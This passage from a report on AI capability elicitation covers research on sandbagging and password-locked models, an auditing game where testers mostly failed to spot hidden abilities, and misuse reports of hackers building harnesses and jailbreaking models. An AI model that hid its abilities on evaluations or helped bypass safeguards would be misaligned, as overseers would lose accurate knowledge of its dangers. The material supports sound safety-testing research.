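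Fine-tuning worked much less well with poor example answers. Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on answers from Llama-7B, an older and weaker model. The locked models became better than Llama-7B but often remained far below their own performance with the password, however many examples they received. A tester with poor examples could therefore recover part of an ability and mistake it for the whole. The researchers point out that Anthropic had tested its Claude 3 models for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning them on answers from an earlier version of Claude, which makes a low score less reassuring.

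This will become a bigger problem if models become better than the people testing them, because nobody will be able to write the correct answers. The testers may still be able to recognise a good answer. If so, they can use reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own successes. In one version, the locked model answered 640 problems and the researchers trained it on the best 64 answers, repeating this up to 50 times.

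This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming, but only if the locked model was already getting some answers right. It worked less well in mathematics when the locked model was imitating a very weak model, because there were too few correct answers to learn from. It failed completely with a model that had learned to produce random text.

Password-locked models may also be easier to unlock than models with naturally hidden abilities. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained their strong models to be good at the task before locking them, which may have made the abilities easier to recover. They tested this with a much smaller model that had been locked from the start of its training. Recovering its abilities took two to four times as many examples, though still not many.

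### Prompting and fine-tuning compared

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues made hidden abilities harder to recover. As well as ordinary password-locked models, they made "circuit-broken" models, whose training disrupts their internal processing of a task when the password is missing. On multiple-choice questions, prompting could recover the hidden ability of both kinds. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered the circuit-broken model's ability. The researchers recommend fine-tuning wherever testers have the access to do it.

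Later results complicate that advice. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, repeated the comparison on models of both kinds using multiple-choice questions. One password-locked model scored 57.8% when they put five examples in the prompt, but averaged only 28.2% when they fine-tuned the whole model, with large differences between runs. They used few training examples, which may explain the poor result, since Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds for multiple-choice questions.

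Niyigaba and colleagues also tested ordinary models that they had told to sandbag, or do worse on a test on purpose. The table shows the models' percentage accuracy on MMLU, the exam-style test. The last column gives the results with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute.

| Model | No countermeasure | Five examples in the prompt | Fine-tuning with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
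| Mistral-24B | 24.3 | 15.6 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3 | 73.0 | 57.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.3 | 51.3 | 60.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16.5 | 20.0 | 74.5 |

Examples in the prompt were the better method for Qwen but made Mistral even worse. A tester who had learned to rely on them with Qwen could have badly underestimated the other models. Fine-tuning improved all four models, but its results varied so much between runs that a single run could also be misleading.

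The researchers then tried switching off some attention heads, the parts of a model that pass information between words. They chose heads whose activity became less closely linked to that of related heads when the model was sandbagging. This recovered more performance than switching off the same number of random heads, and it lowered performance by at most 1.25 percentage points when the model was answering honestly. Fine-tuning only the selected heads worked better than LoRA on all four models in the table.

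Methods like this only help testers who have access to a model's internals. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) acknowledges that its own methods also require this access, and that fine-tuning already recovers hidden abilities for testers who have it. An outside tester who can only send prompts can't use either approach.

### Testers who didn't know what was hidden

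In these experiments, the researchers knew which models were hiding abilities. Real testers wouldn't know, so *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) set up a game between two teams. The UK AI Security Institute ran it with researchers from Anthropic and the AI safety organisation FAR.AI. One team prepared five models, two of which hid abilities. The other three were harmless but could have odd habits, such as using too many double negatives. A second team of three or four people had to work out which models were hiding abilities.

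For the first 160 person-hours, the second team could read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but couldn't train them. It classified only one of the five models correctly, and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. Prompting was a large part of the problem. The team's prompts included Bible verses and instructions to do badly, and some prompts unrelated to the task improved the harmless models as much as the ones that were hiding something.

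The team then had another 80 person-hours when it could also fine-tune the models, usually on one correct answer from a stronger model. This exposed a hidden ability the team had missed. The other guilty model hid its ability only on hacking challenges that required tools, and the team ran out of time before it could set up training for them. Taylor and colleagues later found that training on one example would have raised that model's score by about 35 percentage points. The team still classified only two of the five models correctly.

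This was a single game, and the team that prepared the models was trying to fool the testers, which an AI developer normally wouldn't do. But it shows that an ordinary deadline can keep even professionals well short of maximum effort.

### Revealing an ability or teaching it

When fine-tuning raises a model's score, the model may already have had the ability or may have learned something new. The game contained both cases. The model that hid its hacking ability did 13 points better with the password, but about 35 points better after training. By the formula above, the testers would have recovered about 270% of what was hidden, so more than half of the gain must have come from something other than unlocking the hidden ability.

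Models in which nobody had hidden anything improved too, and one gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions. Most models became nearly perfect at noughts and crosses after seeing one game, but only because their opponent always made the same moves, so they could win by copying the example. The testers also kept whichever stage of training scored highest on the test, which probably made the gains look slightly larger than they were.

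For a safety test, it may not matter whether fine-tuning taught the model a new ability or brought out one it already had. If an attacker can fine-tune the model and a single example is enough to make it dangerous, it is dangerous either way. The difference matters when the attacker can only write prompts, because prompts may not bring out an ability that the model would have to learn through fine-tuning.

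One possible way to tell whether training has brought out an existing ability or taught a new one is to let only a small part of the model change. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tried this with Google's Gemma model, which the researchers believed already tended to express distress. Adjusting 5% of the trainable parameters was enough to bring this out, while teaching the model to answer English questions in Greek, or to mention birds in almost every sentence, took at least 25%. This is promising, but some habits may be easier to learn than others, and a tendency to express distress isn't an ability. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) offers a mathematical framework for the same distinction that could make such comparisons more precise.

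### How much effort safety rules ask for

Developers use tests of dangerous abilities to decide which safeguards a model needs, so a careless test can lead to safeguards that are too weak. Greenblatt and colleagues noted in 2024 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all planned to use fine-tuning in their tests. The companies' safety policies and the European Union's rules describe how hard testers should try to draw out a model's abilities, but their standards differ.

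Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, tests should come close to what OpenAI's assumed attacker could get out of the model. Testers should use the model's most capable settings, a version that hardly ever refuses, and the best harnesses available at the time.

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took a similar approach. It called for enough testing to draw conclusions about realistic attackers, and assumed that they might get past the safeguards or steal the model. Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as of 2025, testers try to add suitable harnesses and other improvements so that they also assess the systems people are likely to build with the model.

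The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, combines the two approaches. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to test a model with at least as much elicitation skill as people misusing it would realistically have, and with tools and harnesses like those in its expected use. They must report their risk assessments to the EU's AI Office, but the public may not learn how much effort went into each test.

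A standard based on "realistic" attackers depends heavily on who those attackers are. A lone hobbyist might spend $50 and give up after a week, while a government could spend millions and hire fine-tuning specialists, so two companies could follow the same standard and run very different tests. To judge whether a low score is reassuring, an outsider would need to know the harness, the budget, the number of attempts, how often the model refused, and whether the testers fine-tuned it and on what. Epoch AI publishes most of this for its Erdős test, including its harness code. Publishing is easier for a mathematics test than for a weapons test, where some of the details could help an attacker.

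### Whether maximum effort overstates the danger

One objection to such demanding tests is that hardly anyone will use a model that way. Few people have $220,000 to spend on mathematics problems, and someone using a company's chatbot usually can't retrain the model behind it. If testers need such resources to bring out a dangerous ability, their result may be very weak evidence of what a beginner could do. It could also lead a company to restrict a model that would have been useful to many people, even though almost nobody could have used it dangerously.

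The usual reply is that users catch up after a model's release, as they share methods and better tools appear. A harness is particularly easy to share because it's only software, and the two settings that tripled an older model's score on ARC-AGI-3 are even easier to share.

The reply is weaker for methods that stay expensive or require special access. Anyone who repeats a $617 run has to pay for it, though prices may fall. Outsiders can usually fine-tune a model freely only if its developer lets people download it. Testers of a downloadable model therefore have good reason to include fine-tuning from the start, since the developer can't take the model back later.

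The objection also depends on professional testers having found the most a model can do. They may have missed a great deal, as the testers in the auditing game did when they ran out of time. A small team with a deadline may get more out of a model than any ordinary user would in the first week, but less than the most successful of a million users will after a year.

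## Who uses models in practice, and with what skill

Trials and red-teaming contests recruit their participants, so they can't show how elicitation skill is spread among people who use models at home and at work. AI companies have records of millions of real conversations, but they rarely learn whether the user's work succeeded, and recent records don't include people who have given up on the product.

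### How a conversation becomes a success rate

To protect users' privacy, Anthropic has Claude read their conversations and answer set questions about each one. *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026), the January Economic Index report, covers a million chat conversations from November 2025. Claude judged that 67% of the tasks had succeeded.

Anthropic's researchers compared these judgements with a person's ratings of a small set of conversations that users had submitted as feedback. Answers to a simple question about success matched the person's ratings better than answers to an elaborate one. Anthropic claims only that such measures are directionally accurate.

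Requests that arrived through other companies' software had a success rate of 49%. This doesn't show that businesses are worse at prompting, because the tasks were different and each record held only one request and its reply, so Claude's assessment couldn't account for any later corrections.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) uses a stricter measure of success. The paper covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, a product that can edit a user's files and run commands. A session counts as a "verified success" only if Claude judges that it succeeded and the record contains at least one firm sign, such as a passed test, saved changes that match the task, or a user saying it worked. Even then, Anthropic can't tell whether anyone later used the code.

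*Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how three outside research groups tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories with Claude's users, who use it less for casual and creative work. Because nobody can read the Claude conversations to check, a badly worded question can put thousands of them in the wrong category without anyone noticing.

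### What novices and experts achieve with a coding agent

For each Claude Code session, Claude also rated the user's expertise in the task on a five-point scale. It considered how precise the instructions were, what the user asked it to check, and whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way round. The rating applies to the task, not the person's job, so an accountant who has never used the programming language Python but knows exactly which rules a script must enforce can count as an expert.

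| Percentage of sessions | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15 | 28–33 |
| At least partial success | 77 | 91–92 |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60 | 80–81 |
| Failed after trouble, with no code written | 19 | 5–7 |

Anthropic adjusted these figures by comparing sessions that had the same kind of work, estimated value, month and subject, and that came from users in similar occupations. Most of the improvement came between the novice and intermediate levels, so users seem to need a working knowledge of the subject much more than a deep one.

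However, Claude rated both expertise and success from the same conversation, which could create part of the pattern. Suppose two people get equally good programs, but only one asks Claude to run tests. That person looks more expert, because asking for checks is one of the signs of expertise, and the passed tests also make the session a verified success. Novices still failed more than twice as often on the looser measure, which doesn't require a firm sign of success, but that measure also depends on Claude's reading of the same text. A better test would measure people's knowledge beforehand and have someone else mark the results.

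Anthropic concludes that subject knowledge, rather than coding skill, helps people use the tool well. But its rating also reflects prompting skill, since giving precise instructions and asking for the right checks are part of operating a model. The result therefore can't show whether subject knowledge or prompting skill matters more.

The comparison of occupations supports the part about coding more directly. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. On the looser measure, the figures were 89% and 88%. Managers reached verified success slightly more often than software engineers, perhaps because they are used to giving instructions, or because they are more likely to tell Claude when they get what they want. Claude also inferred people's occupations from the conversations, and could do so in only about 70% of sessions.

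Experts also got more work out of each instruction. A typical novice prompt led to five actions and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words for an expert. Much of this difference came from the work experts chose. After adjusting for the task, occupation, model and month, Anthropic found that each step up the scale added 9% more actions and 13% more output. Over four steps, this amounts to about 1.4 times the actions and 1.6 times the output, far less than the unadjusted difference.

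### Users who stay and users who leave

In its March report on chat conversations, Anthropic compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else. The longer-standing users were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed. (The report's summary gives this as a 10% higher success rate, which is easy to misread as 10 points.)

Newer users bring different tasks. Requests for haikus and sports scores came from some of the newest users on average, and requests about AI research and start-up fundraising came from some of the longest-standing. When Anthropic compared people doing the same narrow task, the difference fell to about 3 points. It rose to about 4 when Anthropic also adjusted for the model, the country and whether the conversation was for work.

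These adjustments don't account for the people who left. Suppose 100 people sign up, and half of them succeed 80% of the time and the other half 50%. The average success rate for new users is then 65%. If 40 of the better users and 10 of the weaker ones are still there after six months, the average rises to 74%, although nobody has learned anything. A smaller gap between the two groups' departure rates could produce the whole difference that Anthropic found.

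People who signed up early may also have been more skilled from the start. To separate learning from these explanations, Anthropic would have to follow the same people from their first week and account for those who stop. It expects to do this better as it collects more data.

People who had used Claude longer were also more likely to work through a task with it in several steps, and less likely to hand the task over completely. Anthropic had earlier guessed that experienced users would delegate more.

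### Sophisticated prompts and sophisticated answers

Anthropic's January report also estimated how many years of education a reader would need to understand each prompt and each answer. The averages for prompts and answers were very strongly correlated (above 0.92) across both countries and American states. This doesn't by itself show that educated users get better answers.

The subject of a prompt affects how hard both the prompt and the answer are to read, so that conclusion doesn't follow. A question about contract law and a good answer to it are both harder to read than a question and answer about soup. Averages also hide differences between people in the same country, who may get very different answers to equally sophisticated prompts. An answer that is harder to read isn't necessarily more accurate or more useful to the person who asked.

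Another reason for caution is that, in the same report, Claude succeeded less often in countries where people wrote more sophisticated prompts. Among American states, Claude succeeded more often where prompts were more sophisticated, but this relationship disappeared after adjustment for other features of the conversations.

In another Economic Index report in June, Anthropic (2026) compared the reading level of prompts for different kinds of output. Prompts for academic papers were at about university level, while prompts for recipes took less than ten years of schooling to read. On average, Claude's answers required about one more year of schooling than the prompts. The gap was 2.6 years for images and graphics and 1.7 years for apps and websites, which people often describe in ordinary words. It was roughly zero for academic papers, possibly because people paste in a draft written in the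 same style.

Goedecke suspects that the way a person writes changes a model's answer. He noticed that ChatGPT gave Terence Tao much more concise replies about mathematics than it gives him, and thinks Tao's messages signalled expertise. Researchers could test this by asking the same questions in technical and everyday language and having experts mark the answers.

### What heavy use measures

OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) compares heavy and typical users on the same plan, ChatGPT Plus, by how much text the model generates while reasoning about their requests. A subscriber at the 95th percentile used seven times as much reasoning as the median subscriber, and almost three times as much per message. OpenAI's employees averaged 15 times as much as the typical subscriber.

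Some people have read far more into this figure than it measures. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, as saying that the heaviest users "use seven times the amount of intelligence". OpenAI has described the figure as seven times the computing power, which is closer to what it measured, but adds that these people can produce more valuable work as a result. The data don't show that, since a person can use a lot of reasoning because they have a hard problem, are stuck, or have left the most powerful setting on for everything.

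Heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* objects that OpenAI equates heavier use with higher productivity, and that OpenAI would benefit from more use. OpenAI does cite a survey of 9,000 workers, in which people who used more advanced features said they saved more time. But the workers estimated their own savings, and such estimates can be wrong. The developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

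The technology analyst Benedict Evans, quoted in Willison (2026), has a simpler explanation for light use. If people can't think of anything to do with a chatbot on an average day, he suggests, the product may not suit them. Someone who asks for two recipes a week could be excellent at prompting and have no reason to do more of it.

In OpenAI's comparison of countries, Plus subscribers in Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest average use of reasoning. Plus costs $20 a month, a larger share of income there than in richer countries, so perhaps only the keenest users pay for it. Averages among subscribers may therefore misrepresent a country's users as a whole.

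### What people do in ordinary conversations

Records of what people type show elicitation skill more directly than records of how much computing they use. Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index* reports that about half of the conversations in the index included some clarification of the goal, and around 41% included examples of good output. Users told Claude how to work with them in only 30% of conversations, for instance by asking it to challenge their assumptions.

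Users who refined their work over several messages were 5.6 times as likely as those who didn't to question Claude's reasoning, and four times as likely to point out missing context. This doesn't show that refining work makes people more critical, because they also have more chances to object in a longer conversation and more reason to when the task is difficult.

An outside team at Stanford that studied Claude's users found that people set the direction in nearly three quarters of conversations and usually adapted the output instead of copying it. More than half of the conversations involved work that affects other people or is hard to undo. Users often had to rephrase a request or correct a misunderstanding, and the team found that doing so frequently improved the results. In the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, by contrast, many people never supplied information the model lacked.

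### What one successful case can show

Individual cases can show uses of a model that an average doesn't reveal. Tao's conversation shows that at least one person could get ChatGPT to help with a hard mathematical problem. It doesn't show how often such conversations succeed, since Tao had no particular reason to publish dull ones and nobody would have written essays about them.

Readers of Goedecke's essay objected that OpenAI had obtained mathematical discoveries with inexpert prompts. In a version republished by O'Reilly, Goedecke replies that OpenAI had a team of expert mathematicians who checked and filtered the model's suggestions. If so, the company still needed experts, but mostly after the model had answered. Liam Price's proof of an Erdős problem also needed experts mostly at that later stage. These examples weaken Goedecke's claim that knowledge of the subject is the most important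 skill in prompting, but not his broader point that someone involved must have that knowledge.

Cases that companies publish need extra caution, because a company can choose from millions of users. OpenAI describes Mark Jeffrey, a Belgian IT professional with cancer, who used ChatGPT to understand his laboratory results and the rules on paying for treatment. He found a further treatment that his own health system didn't reimburse, and arranged to collect it in Germany. The case shows that someone without medical training can use the model well, but it can't show how many other patients asked similar questions and were misled.

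### What skill the detected criminals had

AI companies also search their usage records for criminals and spies, and publish some of what they find. In August 2025, Anthropic described a ransomware seller who apparently couldn't have written or repaired the core of the software without Claude. It also described North Korean workers who held programming jobs under false identities but couldn't write basic code unaided. In both cases, the model seems to have made up for skills the people lacked.

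That November, Anthropic published a very different case, in which a group it believes worked for the Chinese state had built a harness that had Claude do 80–90% of the work in trying to break into about thirty organisations. People stepped in only for a few important decisions. A small number of the attempts succeeded, and Claude sometimes claimed to have found secrets that were public. The attackers were already skilled, and used the model to attempt far more than they could have by hand.

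Google reported in January 2025 that government-backed hackers were working faster with its Gemini models but had not gained new abilities. Their attempts to get past Gemini's safeguards failed. These attempts were mostly basic, often using jailbreaks that other people had posted online. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about speed and new abilities that October. These findings may be out of date, because models have improved a great deal since 2025.

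All of these reports also depend on who gets caught. Suppose 90 clumsy criminals and 10 skilled ones use a model, and the company that runs it detects half of the clumsy ones but only one of the skilled. Skilled criminals would then be about 2% of the 46 people caught, although they were 10% of those using the model. Skilled people can also download a model and run it themselves, and then no company has a record of what they did.

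Outsiders see even less than the companies do. When Anthropic shared data with the three research groups, it told them about most of the rule-breaking it had found but withheld categories that described how users got around its safeguards. This was sensible and affected less than 5% of the data in each study, but those categories contain some of the best evidence of how skilled the users were.

### How quickly methods spread

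In February 2025, Microsoft described a criminal network in which some members built tools to bypass image generators' safeguards, others sold access to the tools, and customers used them to make forbidden pictures. The customers needed hardly any of the builders' skill.

Fleurique Franke, a Dutch doctor whom OpenAI interviewed, set up versions of ChatGPT that draft replies to patients from national guidelines. A colleague could use them without knowing how to write the instructions, but would still have to check the drafts, as Franke does. Legal products spread expertise in the same way.

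Asking a model to reason before it answers is the clearest example of a prompting method that became a product feature. It took about two years to get from the paper by Wei and colleagues to OpenAI's o1. Even so, OpenAI reported in 2025 that 14% of active users of ChatGPT's paid plan for large organisations had never used reasoning, and 19% had never used data analysis. Building a method into a product evidently doesn't mean everyone uses it, at least while people still have to choose it.

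Newer tools show the same gap. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 social scientists in February and March 2026 and found that 81% had tried chatbots in their research, but only 20% had adopted coding agents. Software developers have adopted coding agents faster. One study Anthropic cites found signs of their use in 16–23% of public projects by the end of October 2025, and a follow-up found more than twice that rate in projects started later. But new projects may attract people who already like new tools, so existing developers may not have changed their habits as quickly as these rates suggest.

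The product can also change how people work, even if nobody advises them on prompting. According to Anthropic's June report, the median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of messages, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single prompt. Claude Code users also let Claude make more of the decisions than chat users did, even when both used the same model. That doesn't mean their articles were better, and the difference may arise because people who want to delegate choose Claude Code.

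Products can make up for vague requests by filling in details or asking the user for them. This sometimes makes the results worse. When people tried to copy pictures in an experiment by Jahani and colleagues, automatic rewriting of their requests made the copies worse.

New users can lower the average even if every existing user improves. Suppose 100 people raise their average score from 60 to 65 in a year, while 100 newcomers join and score 40. The overall average falls from 60 to 52.5. Something like this may have happened with Claude in early 2026, when sign-ups increased. Between November and February, personal conversations rose from 35% to 42% of the total, and the education needed to understand the average prompt fell from 12.2 years to 11.9.

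Forecasts of how fast use will even out are also uncertain. In January, Anthropic estimated that American states would reach roughly equal use of Claude per person in two to five years. With three more months of data, it changed this to five to nine years. Equal use wouldn't mean equal skill. In the coding sessions, people in software jobs and everyone else became more successful between October and April, but the five-point gap between them stayed the same.

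## How to weight an ability claim by the people who would try

When a developer says its model can help people do something difficult, the practical meaning of that claim depends on how many people would try, how skilled they are, and what they could have done without the model. A short calculation can combine these facts, but the several ways of doing it can give very different answers.

### Four ways to count the same people

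Divide the people who would try a task into groups by skill. Let nᵢ be the number of people in group i, and let pᵢ be the chance that one of them succeeds with the model's help in a stated amount of time. Then:

average success rate = Σ nᵢpᵢ / Σ nᵢ

best group's rate = the largest pᵢ

expected successes = Σ nᵢpᵢ

chance of at least one success = 1 − Π (1 − pᵢ)^nᵢ

The symbol Π means that we multiply the terms for all the groups together, which gives the chance that everybody fails.

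For an invented example, suppose 1,105 people ask a model to help them write a program that cheats at an online game.

| Group | People | Chance of success with the model | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 |
| Intermediates | 100 | 1% | 1 |
| Experts | 5 | 20% | 1 |
| Everyone | 1,105 | 0.27% on average | 3 |

The average success rate is about 0.27%, and the best group's rate is 20%. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ × 0.99¹⁰⁰ × 0.8⁵, or about 96%. Anyone selling the model as a programming aid would have to admit that it fails almost everyone, but the game's publisher should expect about three cheating programs.

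### Subtracting what people could do anyway

Some of those three successes would have happened without the model. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape* (Walsh, 2024) notes that a 2023 US executive order required an assessment of how AI can increase biological risk. Measuring that increase means comparing the world with AI to the same world without it.

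Suppose that without the model, the novices would never succeed, the intermediates would succeed 0.5% of the time and the experts 18% of the time.

| Group | Expected successes without the model | With the model | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Intermediates | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Experts | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Everyone | 1.4 | 3 | 1.6 |

Each group has the same expected number of successes with the model, but novices now account for more than 60% of the successes the model adds. Experts account for about 6%, even though each expert gains 2 percentage points and each novice gains only 0.1.

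The chance of at least one success rises less, from about 78% to 96%. If a single cheating program would ruin the game, the publisher already faced a high risk before the model came out. But if each program does separate damage, the model has more than doubled the expected damage.

Now suppose an expert posts a working method online, and the novices' chance of success with the model rises to 10%. The novices would have about 100 expected successes, almost all of the total. The experts' rate would still be 20%, so a tester who only tracked experts would see no change. The chance of at least one success would hardly change either, because it was already close to 100%.

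### Many weak actors or a few strong ones

In the example, the novices' numbers make up for their lack of skill. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) models whether this would happen in a biological attack. The model divides an attack into a chain of steps that must all succeed. An actor's chance of completing each step rises with their "power" along an S-shaped curve, and very few actors have a great deal of power.

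According to *Who Should We Fear More*, an attack would probably come from a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. But as the number of steps an attack requires falls, weak actors can quickly become the more likely source.

As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose 10,000 weak actors each have a 10% chance of completing each step, and 10 strong actors each have a 90% chance.

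| Steps in the chain | Expected successes, weak actors | Expected successes, strong actors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 100 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 10 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 1 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 5.9 |

Each step eliminates 90% of the remaining weak actors but only 10% of the strong ones. If a language model reliably did two of five steps for everyone, the weak actors' expected successes would rise from 0.1 to 10, but the strong actors' only from 5.9 to 7.3.

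How much a model helps also depends on which steps it helps with. Sandberg and Nelson find that when some steps are harder than others, the hardest one most limits who can succeed. A weak actor with a 90% chance at each of four steps and a 0.1% chance at the fifth has a 0.07% chance of completing all five. Making the four easy steps certain would raise that only to 0.1%, while making the hard step certain would raise it to 66%.

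Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that one step is far harder than the rest. He says that anyone creating a new organism that could cause a global catastrophe would have to test how it spreads outside a laboratory, which only a well-resourced group could do. He also says Sandberg and Nelson concluded that the many weak actors make up most of the danger, but in their abstract they claim this only for short chains.

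Montague's argument is about new organisms, so it is weaker evidence about attacks with known ones. He also acknowledges that there is little data and that his model is theoretical. If he is right, it makes sense to conclude, as he does, that governments would do better to look for large, secret research programmes than to restrict what huge numbers of ordinary biologists can do.

### A model with estimates of real groups

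*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the risk from one type of attack, in which a person acting alone tries to start an epidemic with a known virus. For each group of people, the model multiplies the number of people by the share who would want to attempt such an attack and by their chance of success. It then multiplies the result by the chance that an attack causes an epidemic.

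Righetti compares the present with a hypothetical future in which AI lets an additional 10% of science graduates complete the laboratory work and also helps them plan. The trial by Hong and colleagues found no such increase with mid-2025 models. The last two rows of the table come from multiplying Righetti's central estimates, including those for how many people would overcome obstacles outside the laboratory.

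| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Chance of success in a laboratory, today | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Chance of success in a laboratory, with the future AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Would try in a given year, per million capable people, today | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Would try in a given year, per million capable people, with the future AI | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
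| Share of expected attacks today | 74% | 19% | 6% |
| Share of the attacks that AI would add | 12% | 67% | 20% |

Experts account for most of the risk today, but people with less training account for nearly 90% of the increase, a pattern similar to the one in the cheating example.

Righetti estimates that the number of capable people would grow about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. His estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic grows only sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05%, because he assumes that the newly capable people are less likely to want to cause one. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Thorstad (2023) quotes critically in *Exaggerating the risks*, worries that a larger pool of capable people is more likely to include someone with extremely rare motives. Righetti's figures are consistent with that worry, but they also suggest that the danger can grow more slowly than the pool.

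The estimates are very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for the yearly chance with the future AI runs from 0.15% to about 13%. Six subject experts and five skilled forecasters reviewed the model, and their median estimates were somewhat lower, rising from 0.1% to 0.6%. Their agreement is mildly reassuring, but their estimates weren't fully independent of his because they had his work in front of them.

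The estimate also depends heavily on his assumptions about motives. In the table, he assumes that science graduates and other people become twice as likely to try, because people may be more tempted by something they think will work. Without that assumption, the same multiplication gives a yearly chance of about 0.7% instead of 1.1%. Trials of a language model cannot measure how many people would want to start an epidemic.

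### When the simple formulas mislead

The formula for the chance of at least one success assumes that people succeed or fail independently, which is often untrue because everyone may face the same obstacle. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the game's publisher has a defence that stops every cheating program, and that without it each person's chance of success is twice the original figure. The expected number of successes is still 3, but the chance of at least one falls from 96% to about 50%, because everyone fails if the defence exists.

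The formulas also treat each person's effort as fixed. If everyone in the example made ten independent attempts, the novices would have about 10 expected successes, the intermediates 9.6 and the experts 4.5. The experts gain least because most of them would succeed within a few attempts. However, a novice who misunderstands the problem may fail ten times for the same reason. If the 0.1% means that one novice in a thousand has the talent to succeed and the others have no chance, more attempts by the same people will add nothing.

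Many people also give up. Righetti estimates that about 32% of the would-be attackers who would spend one month on such a project would spend three months, 16% six months and 8% a year. The specialists and forecasters he surveyed expected success to depend heavily on persistence. Their median answers imply that 63% of the successes among science graduates would come from people who worked for at least a year. A model that helped only these people would therefore miss most of those who might try. Righetti argues that a model would add many successes only if it helped people who would otherwise give up after three to six months.

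Successes can also differ in how much harm they do. An estimate can account for this by multiplying each group's added successes by the average harm per success. If an intermediate's cheating program spoils twice as many games as a novice's, and an expert's spoils 20 times as many, the added harm is 1 unit from the novices, 1 from the intermediates and 2 from the experts. The experts then contribute half of the added harm, although they account for only 6% of the added successes. Righetti uses the same estimate of deaths for every group, and says that future work could allow for more skilled attackers causing deadlier epidemics.

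Finally, the number of people in each group may be unknown. In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera reports two experts' estimates of how many people in American universities could misuse the genome of a virus. Matt Sharkey of RAND estimated 6,000 to 10,000, and Michael Montague, who wrote the reply to Sandberg and Nelson, estimated 40 to 70. The estimates differ by a factor of roughly 100, partly because the two disagree about how hard the work is.

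An error of that size can reverse a conclusion. With 1,000 novices in the cheating example, the model adds more successes among novices than in any other group. With 100 novices, it adds only 0.1 successes among them, the same as among the five experts, and the most among the intermediates. With 10,000 novices, it adds 10 successes among them, and the other groups add little to the total.

### Forecasting successes too rare to appear in a test

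Developers have a similar problem when they test prompts. A developer may try 1,000 prompts before a model's release, while the public will send it billions. A method that works for one prompt in 50,000 probably won't appear in the test, but someone will eventually find it.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate such risks. It estimates each prompt's "elicitation probability", the chance that the model produces the unwanted behaviour in reply. A prompt that works once in 100 tries has an elicitation probability of 1%, but an ordinary test that records only whether the prompt worked would usually count it as a failure. If each prompt is sent once, the chance of at least one success follows the same formula as for the game cheats, with prompts in place of people.

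The next step is to measure how quickly the highest probabilities rise as the number of prompts grows. Suppose the best prompt in 100 typically works with probability 10⁻⁴, and the best in 1,000 with probability 10⁻³. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. The method assumes it keeps shrinking by a quarter with every tenfold increase in prompts. It would be 2.25 for 10,000 prompts and about 1.7 for 100,000, so the best prompt in 100,000 would work about 2% of the time. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit this pattern to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

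They tested the method on requests for dangerous information, using prompts written by a model. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is impressive for a hundredfold extrapolation, but a forecast of 1% could still mean a true value from 0.1% to 10%. A simpler statistical method underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for their method.

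Jones and colleagues also used their forecasts to choose between many weak attackers and a few strong ones. An automated attacker could spend its budget on prompts from a cheap model, or on a tenth to a hundredth as many from a better one. In one example, the cheap model did better with ten times as many prompts. The forecasts picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the same choice. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

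The results don't transfer directly to real users. Jones and colleagues drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source, whereas real attackers change their approach when it fails and copy methods from each other. The largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many prompts as the test, which is still far fewer than a popular chatbot receives. A beta test with ordinary users would provide more realistic prompts, but it could miss skilled attackers who arrive later.

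### Choosing weights for a purpose

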